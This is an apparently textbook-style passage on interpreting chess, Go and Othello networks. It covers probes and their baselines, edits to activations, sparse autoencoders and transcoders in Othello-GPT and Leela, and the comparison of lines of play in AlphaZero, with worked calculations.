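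The method needs no cut-off between "present" and "absent". The researchers found v using 80% of the data and measured how often the inequalities held in the other 20%. A random direction would get about half of the pairs right. At layer 19, the last one before AlphaZero's policy and value outputs separate, the inequalities held 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces are on the board and 76% of the time for Stockfish's concepts. The rate for themes from the Strategic Test Suite was 92%, but this figure comes from comparing lines of play, so it doesn't show that strategic themes are easier to find in a single position than Stockfish's concepts are. Results at the other layers they tested were similar.

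For pieces, the method often came close to its full accuracy with only ten examples. Ten examples in a space of 16,384 dimensions are easy to separate by chance, so the score on the training examples would be uninformative. The held-out score shows that the direction also works on new positions. Detecting pieces is still easy because the input encodes which pieces are present, so a rate of 0.99 is little evidence of what AlphaZero has learned. The 0.76 for Stockfish's concepts may be more informative, but interpreting it requires knowing how well the same method does on the input.

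### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Othello-GPT shows how strongly a probe's accuracy can depend on the choice of labels. The network receives only a list of moves, and a probe tries to recover whether each square is empty and, if not, whose disc it holds. Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested two ways of labelling the discs on the released network, using eight positions from each of 1,000 random games and splitting the data by game. Linear probes were right 74.5% of the time with the labels "black", "white" and "empty", and 98.6% of the time with "mine", "theirs" and "empty", where "mine" means a disc belonging to the player about to move.

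The network, the games and the boards are the same in both tests. To see why the scores differ, let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then

colour = m × t

with +1 for black and −1 for white. If the network stores m and t separately, a linear probe fails for the same reason as with the opposite-coloured bishops. A nonlinear probe can multiply the two numbers, and Garg's nonlinear probe identified black and white discs with 89% accuracy.

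The relative labels also fit what the network has to do. A single rule for legal moves covers both players when it is written in terms of "mine" and "theirs", but a rule written in terms of black and white needs two versions. AlphaZero's input is likewise always oriented towards the side to move, so "the side to move has the bishop pair" is a natural label. To predict "White has the bishop pair", the probe would have to combine information about the pieces with information about whose turn it is, and a poor score might reflect only the difficulty of combining them.

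### How much of a score the network has earned

An accuracy of 74.5% on Othello squares sounds like fairly good evidence that the network tracks the board. Whether it is depends on how well one could do without tracking the board at all. Many squares are empty simply because nobody has played there, and many discs still have the colour with which they were placed. Garg therefore gave a linear decoder a summary of the moves which records whether anyone has played on each square, who did so and how long ago, but never turns a disc over. The accuracy of this decoder is the floor. The ceiling is the best accuracy the full input allows, which is exactly 1 in Othello because the moves determine the board. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

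U = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

| | Black/white/empty | Mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.762 | 0.803 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 1 |
| Headroom | 0.238 | 0.197 |
| Share recovered | −0.07 | 0.93 |

For "mine" and "theirs", the probe recovers (0.986 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.183 / 0.197, or about 93%, of the accuracy that requires knowing which discs have changed colour. For black and white, the probe does slightly worse than the summary of moves, so its 74.5% accuracy is no evidence that the network represents the effect of the flips in a linear black-and-white code.

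A probe could score below the floor even if the activations contained the flips, because the activations might have lost some of the facts about who placed each disc. To check this, Garg gave a probe the summary and the activations together. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.001 for black and white, but raised it by 0.180 for "mine" and "theirs". The linear black-and-white probe therefore gets no information from the activations beyond the placement of the discs.

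The right floor depends on the claim being tested. A floor based only on the square and the move number is much lower, at 0.62 even with a nonlinear decoder, and the linear black-and-white probe recovers a third of the headroom above it. That would show that the network represents something about which discs are where. Comparing the probe with the stricter floor tests whether the network represents flips, which distinguish a model of Othello from a record of moves. The floor also depends on the decoder. When Garg allowed nonlinear decoders for the stricter floor as well, the floor for black and white rose to 0.80, and the nonlinear probe, at 0.89, recovered 45% of the headroom.

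In chess, the ceiling for a board-state feature is also 1, since a rule computes the label from the position. The floor has to come from the shortcuts the researcher is worried about. If the number of pawns alone predicted whether the d-file is open with an accuracy of 0.8, a probe that scored 0.9 would have recovered half the headroom. Stating the floor before seeing the probe's score keeps anyone from choosing a convenient one afterwards. The calculation becomes unreliable when there is little headroom. With a floor of 0.97, a change of 0.01 in accuracy changes U by a third, so it is better to report the floor and the score side by side.

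### Random networks and shuffled boards

Even an untrained network can make concepts easier for a linear probe to detect. AlphaZero's input contains 7,616 numbers and each layer contains more than twice as many. Random weights followed by ReLU turn the input into thousands of arbitrary combinations, some of which will happen to help the probe. In a convolutional network, even a random filter combines neighbouring squares, so two adjacent stones of the same colour may be easier to detect after one layer than in the input.

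The control repeats the whole procedure, with the same positions, labels and probe, on a second network that has the same architecture but random weights. If the trained network scores higher, training is responsible for the difference. Tomlin and colleagues made this comparison for their imitation network and found that Go terms were significantly easier to predict from the trained version (p = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶). A p-value this small makes chance an implausible explanation, but it does not measure the size of the advantage. The earliest checkpoints in a what-when-where plot provide much the same comparison.

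Comparison with a random network does not rule out shortcuts in the positions themselves. In human games, for example, a castled king usually stands behind a row of pawns, so a probe for "the king has castled" might respond to the pawns instead. That probe would still pass a held-out test, and it would also pass the comparison with a random network, because training may well have made pawn shelters easier to read from the network's activations. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that testing on held-out positions cannot distinguish a concept from a confounder that carries over to new positions.

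Shuffling the board breaks these associations. The researcher moves the same pieces to random legal squares, relabels the positions with the same rule, and runs the probe on them without refitting it. A probe for "the d-file is open" should still work. If its accuracy falls to chance, it probably relied on the kinds of position in which open files tend to occur. The inference isn't certain, because the network never trained on such boards and its activations may be abnormal. A milder version moves only the pieces that shouldn't affect the label.

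Shuffling the labels, so that each position receives another position's label, checks for errors in the procedure, much as random targets do, but cannot detect a shortcut.

### Editing the board inside the network

All these controls concern what a probe can detect. To find out whether the network uses a board-state feature, a researcher can change that feature inside the network and check whether the output changes as the rules of the game require. Othello-GPT suits this test unusually well because it predicts legal moves, which follow exactly from the board.

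Suppose Black opens with d3, which turns over the white disc on d4. Black now has discs on d3, d4, d5 and e4, White has one on e5, and White can legally play c3, c5 or e3. The researcher edits the activations to represent d4 as "mine" instead of "theirs", leaving the list of moves unchanged. On the edited board, White has discs on d4 and e5 and can legally play c5, d2, d6, e3 or f4. If the network uses its representation of d4, the probability of c3 should fall sharply, the probabilities of d2, d6 and f4 should rise, and c5 and e3 should remain likely. If it doesn't use the representation, it will still predict c3, c5 and e3, which differ from the edited board's legal moves by four moves.

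With a linear probe the edit is a simple addition:

z′ = z + a(v_mine − v_theirs)

where the two vectors are the probe's directions for square d4 and a sets the strength. The researcher may have to repeat the edit in later layers, because the network still has the original moves and could work out the old colour again. Two further edits provide controls. A random vector of the same length shows how much any disturbance changes the predictions, and an edit to a distant square that affects no legal move should leave them alone.

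*Emergent World Representations* introduced this kind of test. Edits guided by its nonlinear probes moved the predictions toward the legal moves of the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* later achieved the same kind of control by adding directions for "mine" and "theirs". The success on impossible boards matters most, because the network cannot have memorised what follows them. The tests show that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to predict legal moves, but they provide no evidence about strategy, since the network never learned to win.

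Chess concepts are harder to edit because they depend on one another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is pinned to its king and can be captured. Nobody can change the position to make the queen safe from capture without exposing the king to check or altering many other concepts. Editing the activations avoids this problem, but some activations may then represent the queen as safe while the rest represent it as under attack. No real position produces that combination, so the network's output may be meaningless. The effect of an edit is also harder to check than in Othello, where the rules determine which moves are legal after a disc is changed. No rule determines how much higher AlphaZero should rate a rook move when "open file" is strengthened.

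Schut and colleagues found a practical substitute in the puzzles of the Strategic Test Suite, which have known solutions. If a vector captures the theme of a set of puzzles and the policy uses it, strengthening the vector should lead AlphaZero to choose the listed solution more often. They replaced the activation z with

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the change and β the relative strength of the concept. They then measured the relative change in the number of puzzles solved. At the layers they tested, which included the last two before the outputs separate and one inside the policy output, amplifying the vectors could improve performance. The improvement was larger for vectors that had done better on held-out data.

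The researchers settled on β = 0.01, so the edit adds a vector of length 0.01α‖z‖, while the factor (1 − α) removes a hundred times as much, α‖z‖, from the original activation. This shrinking alone could change the policy's choice, because the later layers contain constants that do not shrink with the activation. The link between a vector's quality and the size of the improvement is evidence that the concept contributes, but it is not decisive, since the better vectors may also belong to themes whose puzzles respond differently to any disturbance. Applying the same shrinkage with a random vector in place of v, on the same puzzles, would separate the two effects.

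## Finding features without labels

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has already defined and labelled. A sparse autoencoder, one type of sparse dictionary, instead learns thousands of directions from a layer's activations. Adding together a few of these directions approximately reconstructs the activation for any position. Researchers then study the positions in which each direction is active to try to work out what it represents.

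An autoencoder usually learns many more directions than the layer has numbers. A layer can represent that many features if only a few are present at a time, because features that rarely occur together can share the same numbers. Researchers call this superposition, and it explains why a single number in a layer often responds to several unrelated things.

### What each kind of dictionary rebuilds

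Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and more than 500 on a chess model of the same design. The chess model had learned to continue the text records of 16 million human games, so it never received a board either. For each position, the sixth layer produces an activation x of 512 numbers, and the standard autoencoder computes

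f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder turns x into f, a list of 4,096 or 8,192 feature activations, most of them zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. If only features 12 and 700 are active, with strengths 3 and 2, the reconstruction x̂ is three times the first direction plus twice the second, plus the constant b_d. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁

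The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which encourages the autoencoder to use fewer of them. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

Because the penalty applies to the strength of a feature as well as its presence, the autoencoder systematically underestimates strengths. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing each strength fᵢ in the penalty with fᵢᵖ and lowering p from 1 to 0.2 during training. A feature of strength 4 is penalized four times as much as one of strength 1 when p = 1, but only 1.3 times as much when p = 0.2, so the penalty becomes close to a count of active features. Other designs include gated autoencoders, which use one set of weights to select the active features and another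 to set their strengths, and TopK autoencoders, which keep the K largest activations and set the rest to zero.

A transcoder rebuilds a computation instead of an activation. Besides its attention heads, each transformer layer contains an MLP, which processes each square's numbers separately. The units inside the MLP are its neurons. The transcoder reads the MLP's input x and tries to reproduce the MLP's output y:

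z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

An autoencoder feature describes something present at one point in the network. A transcoder feature links a condition in the MLP's input to what the MLP adds in response, so it is more useful for tracing how one feature leads to another.

### Giving a feature a name

Neither method names its features. To name one, a researcher collects the squares and positions where it is most active, looks for what they share, and writes a rule that code can check. Two numbers then measure how well the rule fits:

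precision = (squares where the feature is active and the rule holds) / (squares where the feature is active)

recall = (squares where the feature is active and the rule holds) / (squares where the rule holds)

Precision is low if the rule often does not hold when the feature is active, and recall is low if the feature is often inactive when the rule holds. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only if both are high.

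A feature's strongest activations can be misleading. The twenty positions that activate it most may all contain a pin, even though it responds to something else at lower strengths. The result therefore depends on the threshold for counting a feature as active, which researchers usually set as a fraction of the feature's maximum activation.

Using rules like these, Karvonen and colleagues found features for a knight on f3, for a rook that threatens a queen anywhere on the board, and for moves that block a diagonal check with a piece that is then pinned. Each of these features had a precision above 0.95. Many other features reflected only surface properties of the text, such as the presence of a particular token.

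### Coverage and board reconstruction

Inspecting features one by one doesn't show how much of the board a dictionary has captured. Karvonen and colleagues introduced two measures for this, both based on a set G of properties that code can read from the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Coverage finds the best single feature for each property and averages the scores:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g maxₜ maxᵢ F1(φᵢ,ₜ ; g)

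Here φᵢ,ₜ is 1 when feature i exceeds a fraction t of its maximum, and 0 otherwise. A dictionary scores 1 if every property has a feature that detects it perfectly.

Board reconstruction tests whether the features together reveal the position. On 1,000 games, the researchers record which properties each feature predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property holds whenever any feature recorded for it is active. They then calculate the F1 score for each board and average the scores.

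The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a feature is active only when White has a king on g1, a rook on f1 and pawns on f2 and g2. It predicts each of those four pieces with perfect precision, so it contributes to board reconstruction. But White often has a pawn on f2 without the rest of the arrangement, so the feature has low recall for that pawn and adds little to coverage.

| Best score for piece locations | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
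|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The comparison with random weights shows that the features depend on what the networks learned. The dictionaries also lose some of the information in the layer, since they perform worse than the linear probes.

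*Sparse Autoencoders Find Only 9/180 Board State Features in OthelloGPT*, a 2024 report by Huben and colleagues, counted features that each represent one state of one square. This is close to what coverage measures, and even Karvonen and colleagues' best dictionaries reach only about half of the maximum coverage. Their much higher reconstruction score suggests that dictionaries can represent most of the board with features that describe arrangements of several squares. It is unclear whether the network also stores the board as arrangements or the autoencoder introduces them because they make the code sparser.

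The scores in the table are the best from hundreds of dictionaries, so a single training run may do much worse. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight types of autoencoder on Othello-GPT, choosing versions with similar numbers of active features (184 to 260 on average). The autoencoders' reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. A researcher who finds no feature for a concept should try another type of autoencoder before concluding that the network doesn't represent it.

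Both measures also count only the properties in G, so a dictionary gains nothing for a feature that matches none of them.

### Rules for single neurons

Many single neurons in Othello-GPT are quite easy to explain, although researchers use dictionaries on the assumption that single neurons are poor units of explanation. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a decision tree to every neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation through a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about whether a given square is mine, theirs or empty, which square was just played, and which discs have just changed colour.

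Each route through the tree that ends in a high activation becomes a rule, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". (Singh and colleagues number the rows from 0.) This rule describes a legal move at C0 that traps the disc on D1. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may depend on longer conditions or work only in groups.

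Singh and colleagues then checked whether the neurons do what their rules suggest. For each square, they chose one pattern of three squares that makes a move there legal, set the neurons matching that pattern to zero, and measured the probability of the move. As a control, they did the same in positions where a different pattern makes the same move legal. For the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with the chosen pattern and 0.76% of the controls.

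That tenfold ratio comes from a strict criterion. On average, the move's probability fell by 0.062 in the target positions, twice the fall of 0.031 in the controls. In about two-thirds of the target positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. The neurons help predict the moves their rules describe, but other parts of the network can evidently support the same predictions.

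Zhang (2026) applied decision trees to dictionary features instead of neurons, in a transformer trained on 6×6 Othello. In the first transcoder layer, 58.1% of features had an F1 score above 0.99. Automatic rules therefore also work well for some dictionary features, at least in a small game and near the input, where the network has had few layers in which to combine facts about the board.

### A dictionary for the whole of Leela

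Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, built dictionaries for every layer of BT4, a version of Leela with 15 layers and 1,024 numbers per square. They approximated each MLP with a transcoder. For attention they used Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention, which replaces the original heads with thousands of simpler ones. The activation of one Lorsa feature on square i is

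zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w_V · xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the activation on square j, w_V picks out one piece of information from it, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention that square i pays to square j. Because the activation is a sum over squares, its largest terms show where the information came from. A feature active on h7 might turn out to depend almost entirely on a bishop on d3.

Lin and colleagues trained 16,384 transcoder features and 16,384 Lorsa features for each layer, using 800 million squares from Lichess games. In each layer, 30 features of each kind are active on any square. The features only approximate the parts of the network they replace, so they miss some of what it computes. They explain more than 60% of the variance in each part's output, and the attention parts in the middle layers are the hardest to reproduce.

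Three chess players, with ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored samples of features and neurons from 1 to 5. For consistency, or how well a feature's activations fit a recognisable pattern, transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and neurons 2.05. For complexity, the averages were 2.25, 2.54 and 1.45, in the same order. The raters couldn't see which squares the information in Lorsa features came from, which probably lowered the scores for those features. The gap between transcoder features and neurons is large, but there were only three raters. A high score shows only that the raters saw a pattern, so the researchers also tested some of their interpretations with rules.

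| What the feature responds to | Type and layer (from 0) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | Transcoder, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Own pawn can capture a piece here | Transcoder, 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square a bishop can reach | Lorsa, 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Target square of the predicted move | Transcoder, 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Exchange of queens | Transcoder, 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% |
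| Square of the same colour as own king's | Lorsa, 7 | 100% | 8.6% |
| Check that costs a rook or queen | Transcoder, 3 | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Opponent's queen threatens mate in one | Transcoder, 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Source square of the predicted move | Transcoder, 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

These are nine of the 21 features that Lin and colleagues verified, out of nearly half a million in the dictionaries. The researchers chose the 21 because they had interpretations for them, so the table shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

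### Why a tactical feature can have low recall

The rule for "check that costs a rook or queen" matches a skewer, in which a piece gives check along a line, the king has to move, and the attacker captures the rook or queen behind it. If the feature were active on 1,000 squares, 71.5% precision would mean that 715 of them fit the rule. With 11.6% recall, about 6,160 squares would fit the rule in total, and the feature would be inactive on roughly 5,450 of them.

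Lin and colleagues attribute low recall mainly to feature splitting. The dictionary may have one feature for skewers along a rank and others for skewers along files or diagonals, while the rule covers them all. In a related problem, called absorption, a specific feature replaces a more general one in some of the cases the general one would be expected to cover. The limit of 30 active features per square may also exclude a skewer feature when other features have higher activations. A researcher can test for splitting by checking whether a handful of other features together cover most of the 5,450 missed squares.

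The problem may also lie in the rule. If the rule counts every skewer, including those the defender can answer by capturing the attacker, a feature that responds only to successful skewers will have low recall. Similarly, some of the 285 apparent false alarms may be positions where a check wins the rook by a fork. Labels from a short search would separate these cases.

Interpreting precision also requires knowing how often the rule holds. Half the squares on a chessboard have the same colour as the king's square, so a feature active on random squares would have 50% precision for that rule. Skewers are much rarer, so 71.5% precision is stronger evidence for a skewer feature than it would be for a king's-colour feature. If skewers occurred on one square in 200, random activations would have only 0.5% precision.

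### Building a pathway

To find out which features contribute to a particular move, Lin and colleagues steer each active feature separately. They change the network's activation h to

h̃ = h + α·a·w

where a is the feature's activation, w its direction and α the strength of the change. With α = −1, this removes exactly what the feature contributed. The network then completes its forward pass, and the effect on move m is the change in its probability:

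effect(f, m) = P(m after steering) − P(m before)

The researchers keep the features with the largest effects, 200 of them in their main example. They then remove each one in turn and record how the activations of later features change. If removing one feature changes another's activation by more than 10%, they draw an arrow between them. They call the resulting graph a reasoning pathway for that move. They group features with similar meanings to make the graph readable.

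Because the method removes one feature at a time, it can miss features that duplicate each other. If three features carry the same information, removing any one of them may change very little.

Lin and colleagues measured how much the pathways for different moves have in common by comparing the 100 most influential features for the network's top two moves in many positions. The average overlap, defined as the number of shared features divided by the number in either set, was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.63%, or about three features. Randomly chosen features overlapped by 0.17%. The policy therefore uses largely separate features for different moves. In the last layers, the influential features are concentrated on the squares where the move starts and ends, as expected, since the network scores moves using those two squares.

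### A mate in one and two other moves

BT4's policy solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search, so its failures are rare. In one of them, White's queen on h3 can give mate by capturing a pawn on h7. The bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's rook on f7 cannot recapture because the knight on g7 blocks it. The policy gives Qxh7# a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to fxg7+, in which a pawn takes the knight, and 26.1% to Qxd7, an exchange of queens.

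The pathway for Qxh7# contains three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that move information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues blocked this transfer in all three, the probability of Qxh7# fell from 28.75% to 23.35%. Steering the features at α = −2 reduced it to 0.7%, but that doesn't measure their normal contribution, because it removes the contribution and then subtracts it a second time. This may produce an activation that no real position would.

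Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook protects along its rank. In this position it is correctly active on g7 and inactive on h7. The researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook protected the pawn, and the probability of Qxh7# fell to 9.32%. A later feature for squares the queen can target also became inactive on h7. This is the most convincing test in the case because the edit has a clear chess meaning and its effect is in the direction the rules require.

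The evidence about why the policy undervalues the mate is weaker. Removing White's pawn from g2 raises the probability of Qxh7# to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that detects that pawn raises it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network gives too much weight to defence, favouring quieter moves while the g2 pawn protects the queen on h3. In support, they found that removing the pawn feature reduces the activation of a queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37%.

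That feature can explain only a small part of the change. Steering it at α = −2 raised the probability of the mate by 3.62 percentage points, while removing the pawn raised it by about 63. Steering also raised the probability of Qxd7 by 2.03 points, whereas removing the pawn cut it from 26.1% to 0.6%. With the pawn gone, White's queen on h3 really is unprotected, so the fall in fxg7+ may be a sensible response to the changed board. The experiments establish that the representation of the g2 pawn has a large effect on the policy's choice, but the explanation that the policy is too cautious remains a hypothesis.

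### Features in a model of human play

Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on an earlier version of Maia-3, the model that predicts human moves. They used layers 3 and 4, counting from 0, and let features from the first layer help to rebuild the MLP output of both:

ŷ₃ = D₃→₃ a₃ + b₃→₃

ŷ₄ = D₃→₄ a₃ + b₃→₄ + D₄→₄ a₄ + b₄→₄

Here a₃ and a₄ are the feature activations in the two layers, each D holds the features' output directions, and each b is a constant. This is a cross-layer transcoder. It can use a single feature to represent something computed in layer 3 and used again in layer 4, where two separate transcoders would need to learn it twice.

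The team described the first 20 features from each layer. Because the features are in arbitrary order, the first 20 are a fairer sample than a list of successes. In layer 3, one feature marks a square from which the player's knight could give check, another marks an enemy king in danger of mate on its back rank, and another marks a bishop or knight pinned to a rook. The published captions cover 38 features, six of which are marked as not interpretable. A few others have names that join unrelated things, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option".

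Monroe and colleagues named these features by inspection and reported no precision or recall for them, so the names are less well supported than those in Lin and colleagues' table. They also did not steer the features to see whether Maia-3's predictions change. A feature for back-rank danger would be especially interesting to test in this model, because the players it imitates often overlook such threats. If removing the feature made the model predict more blunders at high ratings but had little effect at low ones, that would suggest the model uses it to predict who will notice the danger.

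### A visible cue or a computed continuation

An autoencoder or transcoder trained on single positions reconstructs one activation, or one MLP's output, at a time. Its training doesn't distinguish a feature that represents the result of a tactic from one that represents a visible sign of it. Both can help with the reconstruction and be most active in the same positions. For example, the description of Maia-3's knight-check feature fits every square where a knight could give check, including those where the opponent would capture the knight.

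The two positions introduced earlier, with a knight fork on c7, can test for this. A researcher would run the network with Black's bishop on a3, where the fork wins a rook, and on a5, where the bishop can capture the knight, then compare the features on the squares involved. A feature that is equally active in both positions represents the shape of the fork. One that changes might represent the fork's outcome, or merely that the bishop attacks c7.

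Distinguishing these last two possibilities requires another pair of positions. In both, Black's bishop is on e5, where it attacks c7, and White has an added rook. With the rook on e1, the bishop is pinned to the king on e8 and cannot legally take the knight, so the fork works. With the rook on d1, the bishop can take the knight, so the fork fails.

| Black's bishop | White's added rook | Fork available on c7 | Bishop attacks c7 | Fork wins the rook |
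|---|---|---|---|---|
| a3 | none | yes | no | yes |
| a5 | none | yes | yes | no |
| e5 | d1 | yes | yes | no |
| e5 | e1 | yes | yes, but pinned | yes |

A feature whose activation matches the last column has passed a test that no rule about attacked squares could pass. The result should also hold for other squares and pieces, because a feature could match four positions by chance.

If no such feature turns up, the researcher should check that result too. The limit on active features may have excluded it, so the researcher should look at its value before the TopK step. The distinction may also lie in the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct. To test this, the researcher can replace the original activations with the reconstructed ones and see whether the policy still prefers Nc7+ when the move works. If that preference disappears, the dictionary has lost the relevant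 information.

Even a feature that passes might represent only "Black has no legal capture on c7", which code can determine without following the line to the capture on a8. To bring several moves into the analysis, Cao and colleagues measured how far Othello-GPT's activations move from one turn to the next and used unusual changes in the size of these steps to detect illegal moves. Their score was higher for an illegal move than for a legal one about 68% of the time with the original activations, and about 75% with the features of a gated autoencoder. But the score uses the moves before and after the suspect one, so it detects a disturbance in a game already played. To get evidence about a continuation that has not yet been played, researchers have to compare possible lines, as Poupart's contrastive autoencoders do, or intervene on the representations of later moves.

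## Detecting multi-move patterns by comparing lines of play

Before choosing a move, AlphaZero searches many lines of play from the same position. These include the line it prefers and others that it visited less or valued less. Schut and colleagues compare the network's activations along the preferred line with those along a rejected one, and look for a direction that separates the two.

A researcher could instead label single positions with the result of a search, such as "White can win a rook within three plies", and train a probe on them. This works only for patterns that someone has already defined. Positions with and without a winning fork also usually come from different games, so they differ in pawn structure, stage of the game and much else, and the probe can rely on any of these differences instead of detecting the fork. A slow plan may not be clear from any single position.

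Two lines from one starting position have much more in common. Suppose the activation after t plies is s + a in the preferred line and s + b in the rejected one, where s comes from what both lines keep from the start, such as the pawn structure. For any direction v,

v·(s + a) − v·(s + b) = v·(a − b)

so s cancels. Real activations don't divide this neatly, because each layer combines features nonlinearly, but the comparison still removes many irrelevant differences. Nobody has to name the pattern either, since the search itself marks one line as preferred and the other as rejected.

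### From one position to a set of inequalities

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, Schut and colleagues had it play 1,308 games against itself from a range of openings. They kept the 3,974 positions where the final network and a version 75 Elo points weaker ranked different moves first.

They ran a tree search from each position and took the preferred line to a depth of 5 or 10 plies. They required the rejected line to have an estimated value at least 0.20 lower, a visit count lower by at least 10% of the most visited move's count, or both. Values run from −1 to +1, so 0.20 is a tenth of the difference between a loss and a win.

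The next step pairs the two lines by depth. Take the fork position with White's knight on d5 and Black's bishop on a3, and suppose the search prefers Nc7+ to a quiet king move:

| Ply | Preferred line | White's material minus Black's | Rejected line | White's material minus Black's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nc7+ | −5 | Kg2 | −5 |
| 2 | Kd8 | −5 | Kd8 | −5 |
| 3 | Nxa8 | 0 | Kf3 | −5 |

For a concept that the preferred line promotes, the vector v has to satisfy

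v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t plies of the preferred and rejected lines. A direction that reads only the current material cannot tell these lines apart until the third ply. To separate them from the first ply, v has to respond to something else, which might be the coming capture or merely the knight's presence on c7.

Pairing by depth also ensures that the same side is to move in both positions, so the network receives both boards from the same point of view. The researchers use only every second ply for concepts that concern one player, and every ply for concepts that concern both.

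One rejected line leaves many possible vectors, so the method adds others that branch off later. If z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the activation after t plies of a line that leaves the preferred one after j plies, the full problem is

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T − 5

Schut and colleagues add these lines to reduce noise and to make it less likely that v mixes several concepts. A rejected line is identical to the preferred one until it branches, so comparisons before that point contain no information. With T = 10 and branches after 0 to 5 plies, this leaves 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 45 comparisons between different positions.

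The comparison also changes meaning at branches after an odd number of plies, where the opponent chooses the move. Black's rejected replies are worse for Black and therefore better for White, but the printed inequality still requires v to score higher on the preferred line. A concept such as "White is gaining material" could satisfy every comparison with White's alternatives and fail the comparisons with Black's. For a concept about White's plan, it would be safer to use only the branches at White's moves, or at least to report the two groups separately.

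### Active plans, prophylactic plans and arbitrary choices

Schut and colleagues give three possible explanations for the preference for one line. An active plan increases a concept, such as the activity of one's pieces. A prophylactic plan avoids increasing one, as when a line avoids the loss of a piece, and for these plans they reverse the inequality:

v·z⁺ₜ ≤ v·z⁻ₜ

The two lines may also be about equally good and contain the same concepts to the same degree, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. The thresholds on value and visits are meant to remove such pairs.

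For a single set of lines, reversing the inequality only changes the sign of the solution. If v solves the active problem, −v solves the prophylactic one with the same norm. The optimisation therefore can't show whether White's move improves White's position or stops Black from improving theirs. In the puzzle where Qd2 keeps a black knight out of e4, one researcher might describe the direction as "White controls e4" and another might describe its negative as "Black's knight reaches e4". To choose between these descriptions, they would have to examine other positions where the vector scores high or low. The sign matters more when one vector has to fit several starting positions, because it must point the same way in all of them.

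The thresholds are also a rough test of whether a choice was arbitrary. A large gap in value makes it likely that there was a reason to prefer one line, but the reason may be trivial, such as a piece left undefended in the other line. A gap in visit counts alone is weaker evidence, since visit counts depend partly on the probability the policy initially gave each move.

### The zero vector and a worked example

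As printed, the problem has the same useless solution as the static version, the vector of zeros. This vector has the smallest possible norm, so a solver given exactly these formulas should return it. According to the appendix to the 2023 paper, the researchers used a standard solver from the software package cvxpy, but the appendix mentions no margin or normalisation that would exclude this answer. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) contains the same inequality. The AlphaZero code is proprietary, so outsiders can't read it to see how the implementation avoided the problem.

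The usual remedy is to require a margin:

v·(z⁺ − z⁻) ≥ 1

The margin of 1 is arbitrary, because doubling it doubles v without changing its direction. With this margin, comparisons before a branching point must be dropped, because the difference there is zero and no vector can give it a score of 1.

Suppose the activations hold only three numbers, and two comparisons give the differences (2, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 3). The problem is to minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| such that

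2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1

v₁ − v₂ + 3v₃ ≥ 1

The solution is v = (1/2, 0, 1/6), with a norm of 2/3. It meets both constraints exactly, since 2 × 1/2 = 1 and 1/2 + 3 × 1/6 = 1. Adding the constraints and dividing by 3 gives v₁ + v₃ ≥ 2/3, and the norm is at least v₁ + v₃, so no solution has a smaller norm.

The vector with the smallest L1 norm doesn't always have the fewest non-zero entries. Here, the vector (1, 0, 0) also meets both constraints and has only one non-zero entry, but its norm of 1 is larger than the minimum. Minimising the norm is a practical substitute for minimising the number of non-zero entries.

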